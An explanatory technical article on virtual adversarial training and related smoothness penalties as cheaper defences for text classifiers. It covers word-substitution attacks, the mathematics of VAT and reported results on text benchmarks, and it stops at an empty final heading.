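# Virtual adversarial training and smoothness regularisation as cheaper defences for text models

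## Why is full adversarial training expensive for text?

Full adversarial training for text takes a lot of computation because an algorithm must search for rewrites of the training texts that the model gets wrong. The model then learns from those rewrites. Smoothness regularisation, which includes virtual adversarial training (VAT), is used as a substitute that takes less computation. It adds a penalty or rule during training that discourages small changes to the input from causing large changes in the output.

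### From words to probabilities

A text classifier takes in a text, such as a film review, and outputs a label, such as "positive" or "negative". It first looks up an embedding for each word or word fragment, which is the vector of real numbers by which the model represents it. In the 12-layer version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many of these experiments use, each embedding has 768 numbers. Further layers of arithmetic combine the embeddings into one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

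$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, and the label with the highest one becomes the prediction.

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing one word reverses a classifier's prediction. A sentiment classifier built on BERT labels the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" is changed to "Spotless", it labels the review negative with 100% confidence.

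The altered review is an adversarial example, meaning an input changed so that the model errs although a person would still give the original label. That last condition is hard to check. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, show a review whose predicted label flips from positive to negative when "funny" becomes "laughable", but a reader could object that "laughable" is the ruder word. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, had human judges label original and altered texts. The labels agreed 92% of the time on short film reviews and 85% on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from the other.

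### How a word-substitution attack works

A word-substitution attack swaps words for near-synonyms until the model's prediction changes. Most such attacks are greedy, meaning they choose replacements one word at a time and don't revisit earlier choices. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, is typical. It needs no access to the model's internals, only the probabilities the model returns for each query (a text sent to the model).

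1. Delete each word in turn, query the model, and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. Rank the words by that fall, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 near neighbours from a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, and keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the text. Discard it if a separate sentence-encoding model scores the new text as too unlike the old one, and query the target model on the rest.
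4. If any candidate changes the prediction, stop and return the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise keep the candidate that hurts the correct label most and go on to the next word.

Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT classified 68.3% of short film reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking.

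Three other attacks appear again and again in tests of defences:

- TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, adds typing errors to the near-synonyms, such as a stray space, a dropped letter or a "0" in place of an "o".
- PWWS, from Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and orders the words by their importance combined with the damage that the best synonym does.
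- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, uses a second BERT model to propose substitutes that fit the surrounding sentence.

These attacks have lasted. The experiments in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) still use PWWS to alter their test samples.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training turns an attack into a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that later work builds on. Let $M$ be the greatest loss that an allowed change to the input can cause. Training then minimises the average of $M$:

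$$M(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ M(\theta, x, y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The attacker can change the input by any $\delta$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$ (for an image, say, every change that shifts no pixel by more than a small amount). The loss $L$ grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that makes the loss largest. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the resulting loss over pairs drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

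For images the inner problem turns out to be manageable. Pixels are numbers, so the gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel at once, the direction in which the loss rises. Mądry and colleagues repeat the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

which moves each pixel by $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, after which the projection $\Pi$ pulls the result back into the allowed set. They ran this from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The final losses lay close together, without extreme outliers, and the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. Training can therefore use a short run of gradient steps as a fair stand-in for the true maximum.

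### Why the inner search is hard for text

In text there is no small $\delta$ to add to a word. The allowed set is a list of altered texts, and the list is very long. If a text has $m$ words and each has $n$ substitutes, every word can either stay or change in $n$ ways. That gives $(n+1)^m$ combinations, as Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, note. For a sentence of 20 words with 10 substitutes each, the count is

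$$11^{20} \approx 6.7 \times 10^{20}$$

with the unaltered sentence included. A machine that tested a million versions a second would need about 21 million years for this one sentence. Reviews in the IMDB film-review dataset average 215 words, and with 10 substitutes per word the count for such a review is about $10^{224}$.

One can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding and take a step along it, but the step will almost certainly end at a vector that belongs to no word. Ren and colleagues point out that it is hard to map such a vector back to a valid word. Rounding to the nearest word may return the original or a word with a different meaning. Li and colleagues found, while designing TextBugger, that some word embeddings place "better" right next to "worst".

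A more modest use of the gradient is to estimate each synonym's effect by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two words' embeddings. This straight-line approximation works well for small differences, but the embeddings of two different words are often some way apart. Ren and colleagues tried it on IMDB against a convolutional network (an older type of classifier) that classified 86.55% of unaltered reviews correctly. Random synonyms reduced accuracy to 45.36%, and synonyms chosen by the gradient estimate reduced it to 37.43%. Testing synonyms with real queries, while working through the review from the first word to the last, reduced it to 10.00%, so the queries seem hard to do without.

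Greedy search copes by looking at a tiny part of the list. For the 20-word sentence it needs 20 queries to rank the words and at most 200 to try every substitute. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, measured what this thrift gives up. They attacked BERT on Yelp business reviews with several search methods, all drawing on the same WordNet synonyms:

| Search method | Average queries per text | Successful attacks |
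| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 238 | 54.3% |
| Beam search, keeping the 8 best partial rewrites | 9,674 | 67.3% |
| Particle swarm, evolving a population of 60 rewrites | 28,971 | 74.9% |

The number of queries grows linearly with the text's length for the greedy method with ranking, and quadratically for beam search. The table also shows that the greedy method misses many rewrites that would have fooled the model. Training on the rewrites it finds solves the min-max problem only approximately, because the greedy method underestimates the inner maximum.

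Even the greedy method takes a lot of computation when used during training. Against BERT, TextFooler makes an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review and BERT-Attack makes 454, according to Li and colleagues. Each query is a forward pass, one run of a text through the model. Attacking 20,000 training reviews once takes about 23 million forward passes with TextFooler and 9 million with BERT-Attack. An ordinary epoch (one round through the training set) takes 20,000 forward passes and the same number of backward passes, which compute the gradients. The attack also has to be repeated during training because the model's weak points change.

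### A2T, a cheaper search

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed an attack specifically for use in training, which they named A2T, for "Attacking to Training". Their objective keeps the original text alongside the altered one:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y) \right]$$

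$A(\theta, x, y)$ is the rewritten text that the attack returns, and $\alpha$ (not the step size above) is the relative weight of the two losses. Yoo and Qi set it to 1.

The largest saving comes from the ranking. A2T scores word $x_i$ by the gradient of the loss with respect to its embedding $e_i$, adding up the absolute values of the entries:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

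A2T uses the gradient to rank all the words in a text by importance with one forward and one backward pass, whereas ranking them by deleting one at a time takes a forward pass for every word. The gradient only identifies which words to replace, so choosing the substitutes still takes queries to the model. A2T also replaces the sentence encoder that checks similarity of meaning, which can take up 9 gigabytes of graphics memory. It uses DistilBERT instead, a compressed version of BERT that needs about a tenth of that. It computes each word's nearest neighbours once and stores them. The appendix to *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* sets limits of 20 candidates per word, changes to at most 10% of the words, and 200 queries per text during training.

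A2T first trains the model for one epoch on unaltered texts. Before each of three further epochs, it shuffles the training set and attacks texts using the current model until it has adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set. If an attack fails, it moves on to another text. The model then trains on the originals and the adversarial examples together. When Yoo and Qi varied the percentage on IMDB, 20% gave a more robust model than the other settings, including larger ones.

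A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268. Replacing only TextFooler's ranking step with gradient ranking cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so that change accounts for about three quarters of the time saved.

Six seconds a review is still slow. For a training set of 20,000 reviews, attacking 20% means generating 4,000 adversarial examples, which would take about 6.7 hours before each epoch. Using several graphics processors in parallel would shorten this, and the cap of 200 queries might too, while failed attacks would lengthen it. The remaining time is hard to cut because the attack changes words one after another, and every candidate needs a forward pass and a similarity check. The attack and the training also do not fit into the memory of one graphics processor together, so Yoo and Qi run all the attacks before the epoch starts. By the end of the epoch,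 the model is therefore training on examples generated against its earlier weights.

### Three ways to choose the harmful change

The methods that need less compute add the shift $\delta$ to the embeddings, where gradient steps work again, instead of producing a text. They limit the size of the shift to at most $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation radius. An ascent step, which is one gradient step that makes the shift more harmful, takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of synonyms.

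Altinisik and colleagues describe two versions of this idea. Embedding-space adversarial training searches for the shift that most raises the loss on the correct label. The other version, which they call local distribution smoothness, ignores the label and searches for the shift that most changes the model's output. VAT takes this second approach and measures the change by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are equal. In the table, $f$ is the model's output, $x'$ a rewritten text, $\ell$ the loss and $d$ the distance between two outputs.

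| | Full adversarial training | Embedding-space adversarial training | Virtual adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | the words | the embeddings | the embeddings |
| What the search tries to raise | $\ell(f(x'), y)$ | $\ell(f(x+\delta), y)$ | $d(f(x), f(x+\delta))$ |
| Needs the label | yes | yes | no |
| Produces an altered text | yes | no | no |
| Work per text | up to hundreds or thousands of queries | one or more ascent steps | one or more ascent steps |

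Altinisik and colleagues work out the difference that the label makes in about the simplest model there is, a line $y = \theta x$ with a fixed shift $\delta$. The label-based method adds $(\theta(x+\delta) - y)^2$ to the usual squared error. The label-free method adds $(\theta(x+\delta) - \theta x)^2$, which is just $\theta^2\delta^2$. The label has dropped out, and what remains is a penalty on steepness. The best slope is then

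$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i (x_i^2 + \delta^2)}$$

With a single data point at $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$, the slope is 0.5 without the penalty and 0.4 with a shift of 0.5. On the flatter line, every change in $x$ moves the prediction less, including changes that ought to matter.

Unlike full adversarial training, both embedding methods can apply shifts that don't correspond to any edit an attacker could make. Stable predictions under such shifts are therefore only indirect evidence that a model will withstand synonym swaps.

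### How studies measure robustness

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared defences under common rules in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, using the usual measures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test texts. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the model still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change its prediction. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed.

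The attack success rate appears to count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. On AG News, a set of news items in four topics, an undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 94.5% and an accuracy of 19.1% under TextFooler. The attack thus flipped about 75.4% of all the texts, but the reported success rate is 79.6%, close to the 79.8% obtained by dividing 75.4 by 94.5. Accuracy under attack is therefore roughly clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate.

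Both robustness measures also depend on how strictly the attack is limited. In Yoo and Qi's tests on IMDB, 42.9% of A2T attacks, which work under tight limits, succeeded against an undefended BERT, while 87.5% of PWWS attacks succeeded against the same model. The benchmark of Li and colleagues therefore fixes the limits in advance. An attack may consider 50 synonyms per word and change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. The altered text must score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original, and the attack may make at most 50 queries per word. The same model would look weaker under looser limits, so success rates from studies with different limits are not directly comparable.

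## How does virtual adversarial training find the worst small change without a label?

Virtual adversarial training uses the model's own prediction in place of the correct label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* and tested it mostly on images. It only requires the input to be a vector of real numbers, so it works for embeddings too.

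### Local distributional smoothness

Write $p_k(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to label $k$ on input $x$. If a shift $\delta$ moves the input, the KL divergence between the old output and the new one is

$$\Delta(\delta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\,\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)}$$

The virtual adversarial perturbation is the shift within the radius $\varepsilon$ that makes this divergence largest, and local distributional smoothness (LDS) is minus the divergence it causes:

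$$\delta_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \Delta(\delta), \qquad \mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta) = -\Delta(\delta_{\text{vadv}})$$

The highest possible value of LDS is zero, which a model reaches when no shift within the radius changes its output at all. Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty for roughness, averaged over the $N$ training inputs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[-\log p_{y_n}(x_n) + \beta\,\Delta(\delta_{\text{vadv},n})\right]$$

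The weight $\beta$ balances the two parts. Miyato and colleagues kept it at 1 in their experiments and tuned only $\varepsilon$.

*Virtual Adversarial Training*, a 2017 follow-up by Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, explains the name. (It also drops the minus sign from LDS, so a high value there means a rough model.) Ideally, one would compare the shifted output with the true distribution over labels, but that is unknown for an unlabelled input, so the model's current prediction serves as a "virtual" label. This is a fair substitute once the model has learned from enough labelled examples. Before that, the prediction may be wrong, and the penalty will stabilise it anyway. But an untrained model gives nearly the same probabilities for every input, so the penalty starts close to zero and the labelled examples dominate early training.

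### Why one gradient is not enough

With a label, a single gradient of the loss gives the direction to search in. The same trick fails for $\Delta$. At $\delta = 0$ the two distributions are identical and the divergence is zero, which is also its minimum, because KL divergence is never negative. The surface is flat there in every direction:

$$\nabla\Delta(0) = -\sum_{k} p_k(x)\,\frac{\nabla p_k(x)}{p_k(x)} = -\nabla\sum_{k} p_k(x) = -\nabla 1 = 0$$

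So the first-order term of the Taylor expansion vanishes, and for small shifts the second-order term dominates:

$$\Delta(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $\Delta$ at $\delta = 0$. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, write out the proof that it equals the Fisher information matrix of the output with respect to the input:

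$$H = \sum_{k} p_k(x)\,\nabla\log p_k(x)\,\nabla\log p_k(x)^{\top}$$

In words, $H$ collects how steeply each label's log-probability changes with the input, weighted by the probability the model gives that label.

$H$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of length 1, which $H$ only stretches, by factors $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$ (the eigenvalues). Any shift is a mixture $\delta = \sum_i a_i u_i$, and for such a mixture

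$$\delta^{\top} H\,\delta = \sum_i \lambda_i a_i^2, \qquad \sum_i a_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

The radius works like a budget. Each part of it that goes to some $u_i$ raises the divergence in proportion to $\lambda_i$, so the best use is to put all of it on $u_1$. The worst shift is therefore approximately $\pm\varepsilon u_1$, and the penalty is approximately

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\Delta(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$$

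For small radii, VAT therefore penalises the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Tuning $\varepsilon$ alone can be enough because the penalty depends only on the product $\beta\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the weight $\beta$ has the same effect as multiplying the radius $\varepsilon$ by $\sqrt{2}$. At larger radii, the two settings are no longer interchangeable.

### Approximating the eigenvector by backpropagation

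Computing $u_1$ directly is infeasible for text. A 239-word review with 256 numbers per embedding is a vector of 61,184 numbers, so its Hessian has about 3.7 billion entries. The time to compute all the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the vector's length.

Power iteration avoids this. Start from a random unit vector $d = \sum_i c_i u_i$ and multiply it by $H$:

$$Hd = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i u_i$$

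Each multiplication stretches the vector's component along $u_1$ the most. Repeatedly multiplying the vector and rescaling it to length 1 therefore turns it towards $u_1$, and it turns faster when $\lambda_1$ is larger relative to $\lambda_2$. The method fails only if the starting vector is exactly perpendicular to $u_1$, which practically never happens with a random draw.

The product $Hd$ doesn't require $H$ itself. Because the gradient of $\Delta$ is zero at the origin, its value a tiny distance $\xi$ away is

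$$\nabla\Delta(\xi d) \approx \nabla\Delta(0) + \xi Hd = \xi Hd$$

One run of backpropagation computes the left-hand side. Rescaling then removes the factor $\xi$, which was $10^{-6}$ in the 2017 experiments. The random start is necessary for a second reason, since backpropagation would return only zeros at $\delta = 0$.

Miyato and colleagues found that more search iterations did not lower the test error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 4,000 labelled images. The error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They concluded that $\lambda_1$ was much larger than $\lambda_2$ in their experiments, but cautioned that this is not guaranteed for other data and models.

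The number of labels does give a partial guarantee. Zhang and colleagues point out that the rank of $H$, meaning the number of its nonzero eigenvalues, is at most the number of labels. This bound can be lowered by one, because the gradients in the formula for $H$, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero. For a classifier with two labels, such as positive and negative sentiment, $H$ therefore has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and one iteration finds the right line from almost any starting point. So for a two-label model and a small radius, VAT and label-based adversarial training shift the input along the same line, and the label determines only the direction along it.

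With more labels, one can compute the top eigenvector without iterating, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*. They take the gradient of each label's log-probability, use these gradients to build a matrix with one row and one column per label, find its top eigenvector, and map that back to the input space. This takes $K$ gradients for $K$ labels, whereas a single power iteration takes one. They test this on images and train on the shifted images with the correct labels, so their method is adversarial training that uses VAT's direction but needs labels.

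### The algorithm

With one power iteration, a training step goes as follows. Each "run" is a forward pass on a batch of inputs.

1. Run the model on $x$ and store the output distribution. Treat it as a constant from here on.
2. Draw a random vector $d$ with as many entries as the input and scale it to length 1.
3. Run the model on $x + \xi d$, compute the KL divergence from the stored output, and backpropagate to the input to get the gradient $g$.
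4. Set $\delta = \varepsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$.
5. Run the model on $x + \delta$ and compute the KL divergence from the stored output. This number is the penalty.
6. Backpropagate the penalty to the model's parameters, treating $\delta$ as a constant. Add $\beta$ times the result to the gradient of the ordinary loss on the labelled inputs, and update the parameters.

Further iterations repeat step 3 with $g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ in place of $d$. The algorithm box in the 2017 paper leaves out the factor $\varepsilon$ in step 4, although the formula in the main text includes it.

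Virtual adversarial training treats the stored output and $\delta$ as constants, although both depend on the parameters. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues tried including the derivative of $\delta$ and found it so volatile that the penalty stopped working as a regulariser. Ignoring that derivative gave lower test error and a smoother model. Treating the stored output as a constant too lowered the test error further.

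The quadratic approximation affects only the choice of direction, because step 5 computes the actual KL divergence at the chosen shift. The training step above uses three backward passes (for the direction, the penalty and the ordinary loss), while an ordinary training step uses one.

### A worked example

Take a logistic classifier with two input numbers and weights $\theta = (3, 4)$. It gives label 1 the probability $p = \sigma(\theta^{\top}x) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta^{\top}x})$. Suppose that $p = 0.8$ at some input and that the radius is 0.1. The Hessian is

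$$H = p(1-p)\,\theta\theta^{\top} = 0.16\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & 1.92 \\ 1.92 & 2.56 \end{pmatrix}$$

Start the power iteration from $d = (1, 0)$. Then $Hd = (1.44, 1.92)$, which has length 2.4, and rescaling gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. That is exactly the direction of $\theta$, so one iteration was enough. The eigenvalue is $0.16 \times 25 = 4$, and the approximate penalty is

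$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.16 \times 25 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$$

The exact divergence depends on the shift's direction along the line. A shift of $(0.06, 0.08)$ raises the score $\theta^{\top}x$ by 0.5 and the probability from 0.8 to 0.868, giving a KL divergence of about 0.018. The opposite shift lowers the probability to 0.708, giving a divergence of about 0.022. The quadratic formula gives the same value for both shifts, because reversing $\delta$ leaves $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ unchanged. *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) notes that an eigenvector gives a line but not which way to move along it. The algorithm's choice between the two directions depends on the random start, so in this example it picks the shift with the smaller divergence half the time.

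At a radius of 0.1 this hardly matters. At a radius of 1 the approximation gives 2.0, while the exact values are about 2.42 and 0.78, so an unlucky start finds a shift only a third as harmful as the worst one. Zhang and colleagues measured the error of the quadratic approximation on 500 CIFAR-10 images with shifts of at most 8/255 per pixel, and found average errors between about 0.00003 and 0.0017 for four networks. Those errors are small, but they come from small shifts of images, so they don't show how well the approximation holds at the radii people use for text.

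### How much weaker is random noise?

A simpler scheme would skip the search and shift the input by a random vector of length $\varepsilon$. Let $v$ be a random direction in $D$ dimensions. By symmetry every coordinate of $v$ has the same average square, and the squares add up to 1, so each averages $1/D$. The average penalty is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\, v^{\top}Hv\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\,\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_D}{D}$$

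When $H$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, as with two labels, the average effect of a random direction is $1/D$ of the effect of the worst direction. In the example above, $D$ is 2, so the average is 0.01, compared with 0.02 for the worst direction. For the film review with 61,184 numbers, random noise of the same length has on average about one sixty-thousandth of the worst direction's effect. With $K$ labels, the fraction is at most $(K-1)/D$, which is still tiny.

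Longer random noise reduced test error in a 2015 experiment by Miyato and colleagues, but by less than the two methods that compute a direction for the change. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and searched radii from 5 to 15 for noise and from 1 to 3 for VAT. Test error was 1.11% with none of these methods, 0.84% with noise, 0.71% with label-based adversarial training under the same kind of length limit, and 0.64% with VAT.

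Random noise may do worse than VAT partly because it makes the gradient of the penalty vary more from step to step. To test this, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients of nine random shifts at every update on MNIST, which reduced the variation to roughly VAT's level early in training. They also set the weight on the noise penalty to 7, its best value. Noise still did worse, and they attribute the rest of the gap to the objective. Noise penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, so it discourages change in every direction, including those in which the output ought to change, while VAT discourages change only in the most sensitive direction.

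That explanation is weaker for a two-label model, where there is only one nonzero eigenvalue. The sum of the eigenvalues then equals the largest one, so at small radii a noise penalty with a much larger weight penalises the same quantity on average. This is one reason noise-only penalties remain worth trying for text.

### What the penalty does to a linear model

Linear regression is the one case where the penalty has an exact and familiar form. The model predicts a number $y$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta^{\top}x$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, so

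$$\Delta(\delta) = \frac{(\theta^{\top}\delta)^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\Delta(\delta) = \frac{\varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The maximum occurs when $\delta$ points along $\theta$. Putting this into the training objective and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ leaves, up to a constant,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\theta^{\top}x_n)^2 + \beta\,\varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

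which is ridge regression, the standard method that shrinks weights by penalising their squared length. If $X$ has the inputs as its rows and $y$ is the vector of their targets, the solution is

$$\theta = \left(X^{\top}X + N\beta\varepsilon^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

With a single input variable, $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = \delta$, this becomes the label-free formula that Altinisik and colleagues derive for a fixed shift.

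VAT and ridge are not the same thing in general, even for linear models. Ridge penalises whatever numbers the programmer chose as parameters. If each weight is the cube of a parameter, ridge penalises the parameters, whereas VAT still penalises the weights that act on the input. A logistic classifier brings in a further difference, since its approximate penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

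The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model gives both classes equal probability. With the weights $(3,4)$ and radius 0.1 from before, the penalty is about 0.031 at $p = 0.5$, 0.020 at $p = 0.8$ and 0.0012 at $p = 0.99$. Training can therefore lower the penalty by shrinking the weights, as ridge does, or by moving the decision boundary so that fewer inputs lie close to it.

### Why unlabelled text is useful

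Steps 1 to 5 of the algorithm don't use the label $y$, so one can compute the ordinary loss on a small labelled set and the penalty on every available text, labelled or not.

Unlabelled texts show where inputs lie. A boundary that cuts through a dense group of them incurs a large penalty, so training pushes it towards sparser regions, and texts in the same group tend to get the same label. Miyato and colleagues illustrate this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. After ten updates the boundary still ran across the points, and further training moved it off them. In 2015, with only 100 labelled MNIST digits and 58,900 unlabelled ones, they cut the test error from 21.98% to 2.33%. This method assumes that the classes form separate groups, which is clearer for handwritten digits than for opinions.

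Some later work combines the penalty with entropy minimisation, a term that rewards confident predictions. Adding this term lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 14.18% to 13.15% in the 2017 experiments, and *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) used both terms for text. In the low-data experiments of *Comparing effectiveness of regularization methods on text classification* (2024), adversarial training on the labelled texts plus VAT on the unlabelled ones gave the best accuracy, 97.62%, on DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia articles sorted by category. Gains generally grew with the number of unlabelled texts, though the pattern on AG News was unclear.

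### From pixels to word embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied both adversarial and virtual adversarial training to text. They joined a text's word embeddings into one long vector and ran the algorithm on it, with a single radius for the whole text. The search can therefore spread the shift over many words or concentrate it on a few.

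Unlike pixels, which are fixed data, embeddings are parameters that training can change. Suppose that all embeddings become ten times larger and the weights applied to them become ten times smaller. The predictions stay the same, but a shift of fixed length now changes the scores by only a tenth as much. In the logistic example, the weights become $(0.3, 0.4)$ and the penalty drops from 0.02 to 0.0002, although the classifier is no more robust relative to the size of its inputs.

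To close this loophole, Miyato and colleagues normalise the embeddings. With $v_k$ the embedding of word $k$ and $f_j$ the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts, the model uses

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v)=\sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v)=\sum_j f_j\,(v_j-\mathrm{E}(v))^2$$

Here the square, the root and the division work entry by entry, so every entry has mean 0 and variance 1 across the words of the training texts. Enlarging all the embeddings therefore leaves the normalised embeddings unchanged. Normalisation did not improve accuracy on its own. The baseline error on IMDB was 7.33% without it and 7.39% with it.

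Normalising the embeddings also makes the radius easier to interpret. A normalised embedding with 256 entries has a typical length of about $\sqrt{256} = 16$. On IMDB, a radius of 5 worked very well for both kinds of adversarial training. If a change of that size is spread evenly over a 239-word review, it moves each word's embedding by about 0.32, or about 2% of its typical length.

BERT's embedding layer already applies layer normalisation, a similar rescaling, so *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) leaves out the separate rescaling step and makes the shift proportional to the length of the embeddings.

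### Results on five text datasets

The classifier in these experiments was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time. Miyato and colleagues first trained it as a language model on labelled and unlabelled texts. They then trained the baseline to classify texts, using dropout on the embeddings, which sets random entries to zero. The table gives error rates on unaltered test texts. Elec contains reviews of electronic products, RCV1 contains news articles in 55 topics, and Rotten Tomatoes contains snippets of film reviews.

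| Training method | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | DBpedia | Rotten Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 7.39% | 6.24% | 7.40% | 0.90% | 17.9% |
| Random noise, labelled texts | 7.20% | – | – | 0.85% | – |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled texts | 6.78% | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 5.61% | 7.12% | 0.79% | 16.8% |
| Virtual adversarial | 5.91% | 5.54% | 7.05% | 0.76% | 19.1% |
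| Both | 6.09% | 5.40% | 6.97% | – | 16.6% |

On IMDB, VAT made about 370 fewer mistakes than the baseline on the 25,000 test reviews. Comparisons with random noise help to isolate the effect of choosing the direction. Adversarial training beat noise by 0.99 percentage points when both used only labelled reviews, and VAT beat noise by 0.87 points when both also used the 50,000 unlabelled ones. So the choice of direction matters, as the $1/D$ calculation suggests, but by far less than a factor of sixty thousand.

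The smaller gap between adversarial training and VAT, 0.30 points, probably has more to do with the data. IMDB has two labels, so to second order both methods shift a review along the same line, but only VAT learned from the unlabelled reviews. Adversarial training eventually overfitted, even at resisting its own perturbations. DBpedia is a cleaner comparison because it has no unlabelled texts, and the gap there is 0.03 points, or about 21 of 70,000 test texts.

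VAT also changed the embeddings. Language-model training puts "good" and "bad" close together because they appear in the same sentence positions, and in the baseline "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". It was the 21st after VAT and the 19th after adversarial training, but still the sixth with random noise. If a small shift moves the embedding of "good" most of the way to "bad", the output changes a lot and the penalty is high, so training moves the two words apart.

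These figures come from an LSTM that predates BERT, and a gain of one or two points over such a baseline may not hold on a better model. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), which perturbs embeddings while fine-tuning Chinese text encoders, notes that many apparent gains disappear when compared with a proper baseline that uses the same encoder.

### The failure on Rotten Tomatoes

On Rotten Tomatoes, VAT alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. The dataset has 9,596 training snippets, averaging about 20 words, and Miyato and colleagues added 7.9 million unlabelled film reviews from Amazon. They speculate that because the labelled texts were so few and short, the penalty on the unlabelled reviews outweighed the ordinary loss, so training favoured stable answers over correct ones.

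This explanation is plausible. A model that gives every text the same probabilities has a penalty of exactly zero, so only the labelled loss keeps training away from that useless solution. Adding the label-based adversarial loss lowered the error to 16.6%, the best in the column, which is consistent with this explanation. But the researchers did not test it by varying the penalty's weight. They did tune the radius on validation texts, and a radius near zero would have effectively removed the penalty and roughly matched the baseline, so either they tried no radius that small or the validation results were misleading. The unlabelled reviews also came from a different website, which may have raised the error too.

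### A regulariser and not a defence

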